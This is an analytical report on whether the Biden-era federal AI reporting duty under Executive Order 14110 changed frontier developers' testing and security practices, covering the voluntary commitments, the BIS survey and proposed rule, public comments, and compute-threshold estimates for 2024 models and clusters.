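# Did federal reporting duties change what frontier AI developers did? The evidence from 2023 to 2025

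## The federal reporting duty and the pledges that came before it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Most of it set tasks for federal agencies, but section 4.2(a) told the Commerce Department to require reports from private companies that were developing the largest AI models or owned the largest computing clusters. Developers had to describe their training plans, the security around their models and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duty.

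It is hard to establish whether the duty changed how developers behaved. Seven leading companies had promised the White House much of the same testing and security in July 2023, 101 days before Biden signed the order. When one of them red-teamed a model in 2024 (deliberately attacked or misused it to find dangerous abilities and flaws), it may have been obeying the order, keeping its promise or doing what it had always done. The reports that might show which reason applied are confidential.

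Whether the reporting duty changed what developers did still matters, even though the order that imposed it has ended. A 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409, includes some similar tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary and short of formal licensing. How much is lost by making oversight voluntary depends partly on what mandatory reporting achieved under the earlier order.

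### The July 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce the pledges, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

1. red-team their models, both internally and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns;
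2. work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example through bounties;
5. develop watermarks or similar means of recognizing AI-generated audio and images;
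6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety evaluations behind it;
7. prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI for problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

The red-teaming pledge lists dangers to examine: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination. The information-sharing pledge is much looser. Companies would "work toward" sharing information through some kind of forum and would engage with governments "as appropriate", but none promised to give a particular test result to a particular official.

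The July 2023 commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which the text illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold from the industry frontier to the signing company's own most powerful model. Without that change, a company well behind GPT-4 could have signed and taken on very few obligations. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

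The signers intended the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The executive order evidently did not count as such regulation, since the White House announced Apple's signature on the pledges nine months after Biden signed the order. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the pledges remained in effect after Trump revoked the order. They also identify the pledges' main weakness, which is that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

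Some of the July text may have described existing practices. The law firm Slaughter and May remarked in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would already red-team their models before release, and that the commitment left open what the testing would look like and who would do it. OpenAI wrote in *Moving AI governance forward* that it would "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices, which suggests the work was already under way. A practice that appears in both the pledges and the order could therefore predate both.

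### What section 4.2(a) required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models". *The AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are useful in many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Interim thresholds of computing power determined which models and computing clusters were covered. The official text (Federal Register, 2023) lists four reporting items.

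- Developers had to report any ongoing or planned work to train or produce such a model, and the physical and digital protections around the training process.
- They had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them.
- They had to report the model's results in relevant red-team tests, along with mitigations and other measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.
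- Any company, person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power.

The third item required developers to report test results, but Section 4.2(a) did not require them to run a test, bring in outside testers or reach a passing score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards body, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A developer that had not tested for these dangers therefore had no results to send to Commerce.

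The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promised that the order's measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy before companies make them public", which is far more than a reporting requirement can do. The duty could still have affected testing indirectly, because a company that expects to describe its biological-weapons tests to the government periodically has a reason to run some.

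The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. Neither that power nor section 4.2(a) allowed Commerce to approve or block a model's release.

Journalists noticed the gap within days. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) observed that the order set up no licensing regime and that it was unclear what the government could do if it disliked a company's test results. A senior official said the White House had not considered restrictions such as removing systems that were already public, according to CIO Dive, which also faulted the order for imposing no consequences on businesses that failed to comply. That is a fair reading of the order, but the Act has its own penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*,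 willful failure to provide required information carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company of this size, but a prison term would be more serious for an executive.

The same provision is why outsiders cannot read the reports. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its submission unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully discloses it risks the same penalties. This protection comes from the Act, so it did not end when the order did.

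The reporting duty also might not have survived a court challenge. A president can bind private parties by executive order only with power granted by the Constitution or Congress, and the law firm Morrison Foerster treated it as an open question whether the Defense Production Act extended to safety tests on commercial AI models.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the July 2023 commitments with section 4.2(a) alone, leaving out the rest of the order.

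| Subject | July 2023 commitments | Section 4.2(a) | Status in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external testing before major releases of covered models | Report results of relevant tests; no duty to test | Testing pledged; compulsory reporting of results new |
| Mitigations | No separate promise, though public reports cover safety evaluations | Describe measures taken to meet safety objectives | Partly pledged |
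| Security of weights | Cybersecurity, limited access, insider-threat detection | Describe physical and cybersecurity measures | Security pledged; describing it to government new |
| Ownership of weights | Nothing | Report who owns and possesses them | New |
| Training plans | Nothing | Report ongoing and planned training, and its protection | New |
| Computing clusters | Nothing | Report existence, location and computing power | New |
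| Information for government | "Work toward" sharing, through a forum | Report to Commerce on an ongoing basis | Loosely pledged; fixed content new |
| Information for the public | A report on each significant new model | Nothing | Pledge only |
| Bounties, watermarks, societal research, beneficial uses | Pledged | Nothing | Pledge only |
| Enforcement | None | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | New |

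The red-teaming provisions in the order and the July pledge are similar enough to suggest that the order's drafters worked from the pledge. Three of the order's four test subjects (biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication) appear in the pledge almost unchanged. The fourth, influencing real or virtual events through software or tools, resembles the pledge's item on tool use and physical systems. The order left out chemical and radiological weapons and societal harms, and had no provisions on outside testers or publication. A developer that did only what section 4.2(a) required would therefore have broken its July pledge.

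Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the UK's AI Safety Summit that the order built on the voluntary commitments by having her department ask developers to disclose their red-teaming, safety and cybersecurity measures (Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). On that account, developers would disclose under the order the measures they had already pledged to take. Fortune (2023) instead emphasized that a voluntary promise to share information had become legally binding. Both descriptions fit the order's text, and neither says that the order created a new duty to test.

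There is more public evidence about what developers had already pledged to do than about what the federal duty added. The new items, such as advance notice of training runs and the location of computing clusters, went into confidential files. Outsiders can mostly examine only published test results, safety policies and system cards (developers' public reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests), and the pledges already covered much of that.

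### Timeline

- **July 21, 2023.** Seven companies sign the voluntary commitments.
- **September 12, 2023.** Eight more sign a version with a revised scope.
- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 26, 2024.** Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues a mandatory survey to collect the first reports, two days before the order's deadline.
- **July 26, 2024.** The White House announces that Apple has signed the commitments.
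- **September 11, 2024.** BIS publishes a proposed rule for quarterly reports, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).
- **January 20, 2025.** Trump revokes the order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

The survey and the revocation were 360 days apart, a short time for a company to change how it builds and tests models. The starting point is also debatable, because developers knew the duty's terms from October 30, 2023, but Commerce did not demand anything of them until late January. They also had earlier warning. The July announcement said that the administration was developing an executive order, and the September one called the pledges a "bridge to government action". A company that tightened its testing in the autumn of 2023 might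 have been preparing for rules it expected. Comparing conduct before and after October 30 would count that preparation as ordinary practice and so understate the effect of regulation.

### Three possible findings

The duty changed practice if developers tested, secured, disclosed or held back models in ways they otherwise would not have. It codified existing practice if they would have done the same without it. It kept practice from slipping if they would otherwise have done less over time, perhaps because competition made the July promises harder to keep.

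Whether the reporting duty changed what developers did depends on what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. Wang and colleagues face the same problem with the pledges. They recommend that companies publish progress reports, partly to clarify whether the companies did anything they would not have done otherwise.

It is especially hard to tell whether the reporting duty codified existing practice or kept it from slipping, because we would expect steady testing throughout 2024 in either case. The revocation offers a partial test. Some standards should have fallen after January 2025 if the duty had been holding them up, but stayed much the same if it had only codified them. However, the administration also changed that month, and Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, expected the new one to focus less on safeguards and more on speeding up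 AI development. A company might relax its standards in response to that shift whether or not it still had to report to Commerce.

The answer can also differ by type of conduct. A company that completed the January 2024 survey gave the government information that no law had previously required. That is almost by definition a change in information sharing, though a small one if the company was already briefing officials informally. We can't infer from it whether the company ran an extra test or delayed a launch. A change also need not be an improvement. Morrison Foerster expected that some companies would be tempted to build models and clusters just below the reporting thresholds.

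### Rival causes

The July 2023 commitments are the most obvious alternative explanation for anything developers did in 2024. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, had every reason to praise the order, but he credited the commitments with one visible practice. He told MLex that companies had "committed to and have lived up to" publishing a model card with each major new system.

Other parts of the order could also have affected developers. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies. NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Raimondo created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a Commerce body that tests models, to carry out the order's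 priorities, and in 2024 it reached voluntary testing agreements with two developers. A developer that improved its biological-risk tests in late 2024 might have done so because of advice or contact with government scientists, and not because of the reporting duty.

The G7 governments issued a code of conduct for advanced AI developers on the day Biden signed the order, and it also called for red-teaming, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* notes. The UK summit at Bletchley Park opened two days later. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Timing alone cannot separate the effects of the G7 code or the UK summit from those of the order. The Seoul commitments are slightly easier to separate because they came later and had less influence on safety policies published before May 2024 than on those published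 afterward.

Companies also had legislation to prepare for. The European Union was finalizing its AI Act, and California legislators debated SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, through much of 2024 until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The US duty took effect first. Lawfare reported that developers already had to send Commerce their safety results while the EU's law was still provisional. Even so, a global company building a testing program in 2024 would have had reason to design it around the EU's rules, which carried fines and looked likely to last, while the US duty rested on an executive order that any later president could undo.

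Commercial reputation is the oldest of these causes. Michigan Public (2023) reported that technology companies were already red-teaming their own products when Biden signed the order, and the July commitments describe red-teaming as essential to successful products and public confidence. Making the pledges public added to this pressure. The law firm DWT saw "some measure of accountability" in them while binding rules were still to come (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Companies have reputations to protect with or without a federal order, so this motive would explain steady testing from 2023 to 2025 better than a sudden change in early 2024, when Commerce's first demands arrived.

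## What official records and company statements say about the reports

To carry out the reporting duty, BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, according to the Federal Register notice of its later proposed rule. Raimondo announced the plan at a Hoover Institution event at about the same time, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

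BIS collected the reports by survey, which limited who had to report and when. It relied on its existing rules for studying the defense industrial base. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that under those rules, nobody has to respond until BIS issues a survey, so a developer that BIS overlooked had no survey to complete. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the January survey is the only collection that BIS described in its September notice. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have reported whatever had changed since then, which suggests that BIS had no routine way to collect updates between surveys. A company that redesigned its biological-weapons tests in May 2024, for example, might not have had to tell BIS until BIS asked again.

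### What BIS asked

Some of the best public evidence about the questions comes from a trade group's complaints. SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, sent BIS suggestions for revising the survey in October 2024. Its letter indicates that BIS asked about:

- models' scores on a set of general performance benchmarks;
- evaluations for dangerous capabilities;
- pauses in development or deployment;
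- the part that outside evaluators play in a company's decisions.

SIIA also wanted the survey to allow more open-ended answers, which implies that some questions offered only fixed choices. If the letter describes the survey accurately, BIS asked about pauses and outside evaluators, neither of which section 4.2(a) mentions.

In the letter, SIIA also told BIS that outside evaluators provided valuable input but were not usually in a position to decide whether a model was suitable for deployment. It said that asking whether a company had put the right mitigations in place would often make more sense than asking about a pause. It referred to safety frameworks "for those who have adopted them", so it evidently thought some companies had not. Almost nine months after the survey, SIIA was asking BIS to fit its questions to what companies already did. That is modest evidence that the survey had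 not changed these practices, although a trade group would prefer questions that its members can answer comfortably.

The one change SIIA reported since the survey was that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had agreed on principles for calculating how much computing power goes into training a model. A reporting threshold based on computing power gives companies a reason to agree on how to count it. But the EU's AI Act also uses such a threshold, and SIIA did not say that the survey prompted the agreement. Even if the survey did, it affected how companies measured their models, not how they tested them.

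### What officials said they received

The September 2024 notice referred to companies that had completed the survey. That month, the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in its account of the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, that Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers. The White House made the fullest official claim in October, at the order's first anniversary, when it announced that developers of the most powerful systems had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

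The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats the claim in almost identical words, so it does not count as a second confirmation. The claim is still credible because SIIA, in its letter, treats the survey as something its industry had already dealt with, and because companies had little reason to risk criminal penalties by ignoring it. But the administration was listing its own achievements and chose which details to include.

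Neither statement named the companies or said how many there were, whether they had all answered in full, or which models the test results covered. The White House did say that the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements covered two leading developers. The missing information about models matters because BIS had written a month earlier that the order's computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds for models and clusters. Companies may have sent results for models below the threshold or for models still in development, but the announcement does not specify which.

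Officials may also have had trouble comparing the results they received. When the survey began, companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests but did not have to follow a common standard, which NIST had yet to develop, according to *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (2024), an Associated Press story published by Local 10. Two companies could both have reported that their models gave little help with biological weapons, even if one had run much harder tests than the other.

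### What the government could do with the answers

Buchanan told the Associated Press in that story that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". BIS described a different purpose in its proposed rule, where it had to connect the reports to national defense. It said that the information would help the government decide:

- whether to stimulate the development of particular kinds of models;
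- whether models were reliable enough for defense products;
- whether they were secure enough against cyberattack;
- whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities or preventing theft and misuse.

These are mostly decisions for the government. A company could answer every question without changing its safeguards, and BIS would still have obtained what it said it needed. The October statements did not identify any decision that officials had made because of the answers.

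BIS also had limited capacity to act on what it learned. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official who later signed the proposed rule, told senators in July 2024 that the bureau's budget had barely kept up with inflation for a decade and that it needed roughly $100 million to modernize antiquated computer systems (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, 2026). She also asked for authority to bring in technical experts temporarily. Her testimony shows that the bureau responsible for analyzing the AI reports thought it was short of money and technical expertise. She was mainly discussing export controls, however, so it does not show that the reports went unread.

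In the same testimony, Kendler, a senior official, spoke about BIS surveys in general. She said the Defense Production Act allowed the bureau to issue "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" that informed export controls and other national security work. She did not mention the AI survey at the hearing, and no senator asked her about it. Her description makes it plausible that BIS used the AI survey answers for export policy, but it doesn't establish that BIS did.

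### Why the answers stayed confidential

The Defense Production Act's limits on disclosure applied to the survey, and BIS said it would treat everything companies submitted under the proposed rule as confidential. This is sensible in practice because BIS surveys routinely ask companies for financial and technical information that they would not want competitors to see. The AI reports could also describe where model weights are stored and how they are protected, which would help anyone planning to steal them.

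Some people who wanted stronger oversight accepted much of this case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggested three levels of confidentiality in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). The highest level would cover algorithmic secrets, and probably the location of weights and cybersecurity details. Evaluation results could go to selected agencies without becoming public, and general information that posed little risk would need less protection. MIRI also recommended sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests with the AI Safety Institute. The institute was in the same department as BIS, so the recommendation suggests that outsiders could not assume the two were already sharing results.

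MIRI's distinction is useful because secrecy about weights does not explain every gap in the public record. The October statements left out even the number of survey respondents, which would not seem to reveal any company's secrets.

Industry groups wanted more protection for the reports. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. It also objected to sending sensitive material by email, particularly as an encrypted attachment with the password emailed separately. Such a specific objection might mean that companies had submitted their survey answers that way, but SIIA did not say so.

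In January 2025, a year after the survey, the Associated Press reported that little was publicly known about how the confidential exchanges had worked in practice. Its story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, confirmed that the requirement had stayed in effect until Trump revoked the order, but gave no details of what companies had sent.

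### The quarterly rule that never took effect

The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with a regular schedule. Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any above-threshold training run or computing cluster it planned for the next six months. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with no more activity to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

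Under the proposal, BIS could have asked about the same subjects as section 4.2(a). It could also have asked for other information on a model's safety and reliability, or on activities that raised national security concerns. This catch-all would have let officials ask about almost any safety practice, but the proposal did not require any tests or set a minimum standard for safeguards.

BIS never finalized the rule. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, a little over three months before Trump revoked the order. No quarterly report came due, so the rule could have influenced companies only by leading them to prepare for it. The public comments are also limited as evidence because they mostly predict the effects of a system that never operated.

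### Industry's objections

Industry complained mainly about paperwork. BIS estimated that the rule's survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) divided this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each and called the result a vast underestimate. SIIA and the US Chamber of Commerce did the same calculation and reached much the same conclusion. SIIA and CCIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for annual reports only.

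None of the three offered a better estimate. The Chamber said it had surveyed its members, while SIIA and CCIA cited companies' experience. Some of that experience may have come from completing the January survey, in which case it would be evidence of a real burden. But SIIA has nearly 400 members, and it did not say how many of those it consulted had received the survey.

The Chamber also wrongly described 333 hours as the maximum for each company, when it is the lowest average that BIS's numbers allow. If the total is 5,000 hours, 15 companies would spend an average of 333 hours each, but five would average 1,000. Even 1,000 hours is only about half a year's work for one person. CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research center, noted that the requirements applied only to models whose computing cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company seems very unlikely to change its plans for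 such a model because of that much paperwork.

The Chamber's letter said that reports would involve the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who support each team. If this is right, reporting would have changed something inside companies, because red-teamers would have had to explain their results to lawyers preparing a government filing. That might have made a company more careful about its tests or about how it described them. However, the Chamber was predicting a burden and did not say that either change had happened.

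CCIA thought the definition of a "training run" was unclear, which would have affected what companies counted as reportable. It asked BIS to list the activities that did not require a report. It also wanted BIS to consult openly when drafting its standard questionnaire. Companies could then have prepared for the questions, and outsiders could have compared company practice with a public text.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported collecting data on the AI industry but objected to BIS using computing power to decide who must report. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argued that computing power is a poor guide to risk, because a model trained with less of it can still perform very well. It also warned that the rule would discourage open-source projects, whose many informal contributors may not know who "owns" a model. The first argument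 is a serious criticism of what the duty covers. The second is weaker, because BIS expected every covered entity to be a well-resourced technology company, and an informal group of volunteers is unlikely to have enough computing power to cross the threshold.

### What supporters thought the reports lacked

Supporters of the rule also had complaints, which are at least as useful for judging what the reports could have achieved. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, worried that BIS would see only selected results. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, argued on its behalf that companies usually report average results and sometimes discard unusual ones. For a danger like biological weapons, a rare result may be the most important. He asked BIS to collect the raw data from red-team exercises, along with anonymized profiles of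 the testers that disclosed their expertise and conflicts of interest.

Chaudhry also wanted a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS directly, which would guard against misleading company reports and alert the government to honest disagreements among researchers. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly recommended a voluntary channel for staff and third parties. The reports were companies' own accounts of their work. Even if BIS published every survey answer, we would know only what developers told the government about their tests and would need other evidence to establish how good the tests were.

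Chaudhry also asked for notice of unforeseen model behavior within a week of discovery. MIRI considered a quarterly schedule generally appropriate but wanted extra reports when plans changed, for example within a week of a company deciding to train a model above the threshold. It warned that a company might otherwise have an incentive to start a risky training run just after filing a report. That would be an unwelcome change in behavior caused by the duty, but MIRI offered no evidence that any company had done this after the January survey.

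MIRI also explained how a question might improve safety without ordering developers to act. It proposed asking them how they would shut down a dangerous model, who could make that decision and whether they had practiced a shutdown. MIRI thought that asking "may encourage the development of robust protocols where they are lacking". This is probably the most plausible way for a reporting duty to change practice. Some of BIS's questions in January 2024 could have had the same effect, but MIRI was describing what it hoped future questions would do, not a result of the survey.

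### Political objections and officials' recollections

Much of the public argument about the duty was over whether it should exist. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, questioned Raimondo about its legal basis at a budget hearing. He said Congress had intended the Defense Production Act for securing munitions in wartime, and the AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that modern defense depended on technologies such as AI, semiconductors and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) presents the exchange from an opponent's point of view. The excerpt it published is about legal authority and does not cover what companies had reported or changed.

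Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump and sits on Meta's board, said in the summer of 2024 that he worried about the United States choosing to "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China and other countries moved ahead. The Associated Press presented this as criticism of the government's scrutiny of AI companies. Andreessen was taking a political position on regulation in general, and in the quoted remarks he did not mention any model that a company delayed or any test that it added because of the survey.

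Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, gave a more mixed assessment when the order ended. He called it overly long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and said there were parts "that we strongly agree with". Scale had joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Wang was in Washington for Trump's inauguration, so he had reasons to avoid criticizing either administration. His remarks are weak evidence, but we would expect stronger criticism from an executive who had found the order a serious obstacle.

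In an excerpt from a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, reproduced in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan said that the administration's officials were building a foundation for something that would not arrive during their time in office. If they saw the reporting duty the same way, its main value would have been to prepare the government for later models. A lack of visible change in companies' conduct during 2024 would then be less of a failure than it looks, because the government would have gained some early knowledge and a way to ask for more.

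CSET had made a similar case for the duty in early 2024. It called the compliance burden minimal, because companies would be reporting tests they were "likely already performing", and argued that the government should know if they were not. It thought the order was ambiguous about whether companies had to test at all, and urged Congress to clarify this. It also argued that early warning helps little if the government cannot respond, and suggested that Congress consider giving it authority to halt a dangerous system. CSET expected the duty to lead to little new testing by companies, and thought most of the benefit would come from what the government learned.

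The October 2024 statements fit that expectation. If companies reported their training plans and computing clusters, as officials said, the reporting duty is the most likely reason, since the July 2023 commitments covered neither. The red-team results are harder to attribute to the duty. A developer could have sent Commerce complete and honest results from tests it would have run anyway, and described safeguards it had built before the order.

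## Which models and computing clusters crossed the reporting thresholds

The reporting duty applied only to companies working at a very large scale. The order set interim thresholds for that scale and told Commerce to define its own. Judging by public estimates, the general-purpose models available in 2024 probably all fell below the threshold for models. This makes it harder to argue that the duty changed how developers tested those models, although it could still have applied to the same companies because of larger models they were training or planning.

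### The thresholds

Under the order's text in the Federal Register, a model met the reporting threshold if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A computing cluster met the reporting threshold if its machines were in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

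BIS's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections, and dropped the single-data-center condition, which would have brought in some clusters spread across several sites.

A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, partly because components fail. At 30 percent of the maximum, the job would take 39 days. A cluster one-fifth as powerful, running at the same percentage of its maximum, would need a little over six months, so a developer could have crossed the threshold for models without owning a reportable cluster.

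### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train a model if they know its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the result means working backward through the same parameters, which takes about four more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, therefore multiplies the initial two operations by three. It leaves out the "attention" calculations that relate tokens to one another, because they typically used less than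 10 percent of the total computation in the models it covered.

BIS's proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A company that counted them as one would have reported half as much computing power for the same model.

Meta published both inputs for its largest model of 2024 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

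6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That matches the total Meta gives in the paper and is 38 percent of the threshold. To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as it used. Meta's total covers only the main stage of training, while BIS's proposed definition of training also included later fine-tuning. To push the model over the threshold, fine-tuning would have had to use over 1.6 times as much computing power as the main stage. This is very unlikely given the relatively simple procedure Meta describes.

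### How many chips make a reportable cluster

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large models in 2024. It performs more operations per second when it stores each number in fewer bits, though its calculations are then less precise. According to SemiAnalysis' *100000 H100 Clusters*, 100,000 H100s have a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.98 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers. A company would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold at 16 bits, or about 50,500 at 8 bits.

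Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified which numerical precision to use. The proposed rule told companies to ignore "sparsity", a hardware shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and can double a chip's rated speed. If companies had counted sparsity, about 25,000 H100s would have been enough to reach the computing cluster threshold at 8-bit precision.

Whether xAI's Memphis cluster crossed the threshold depends on the numerical precision used to calculate its computing capacity. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said the cluster had 100,000 H100s when the company switched it on in September 2024. That many chips would put its capacity 1 percent below the threshold at 16-bit precision and at nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. The threshold's wording, "theoretical maximum," favors the 8-bit figure, but developers commonly trained with 16-bit numbers, as OpenAI did for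 GPT-4 according to SemiAnalysis.

The answer may not have mattered much, since the order covered anyone developing a "potential" large cluster and Musk was already promising to double the size of this one. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs* reports that xAI was later using 230,000 chips to train its Grok models. Those chips would exceed the threshold at either precision if they formed one cluster, but the duty had ended by then.

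These clusters were far larger than those used to train the previous generation of models. SemiAnalysis estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, a cluster with a peak speed of 6 percent of the reporting threshold.

### Estimates for the leading models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump had revoked the order in January, the month before Grok 3's release.

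The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some leading models. The last two came out after the duty ended.

| Model | Training operations | Relative to 10^26 | Main basis of estimate | Epoch AI's precision label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | Benchmark scores and hardware | Low |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16% | Benchmark scores | Low |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Benchmark scores | Low |
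| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | Benchmark scores and cost | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Parameters and training data | High |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | Hardware, training time and company statements | High |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Benchmark scores | Low |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | Hardware, training time and company statements | High |

Many of these estimates are rough. When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI infers the computing power used from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose true figures it knew, and the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For example, its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third too low.

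An average error would leave GPT-4o below the threshold, at 8.4 × 10^25, but an error near the top of the range would put it well above. It seems unlikely that all the low-precision estimates are wrong by enough to matter, but we can't rule out that one model crossed the threshold in 2024. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's o1, released that year, because its method does not work for reasoning models, which use extra computing power when answering questions.

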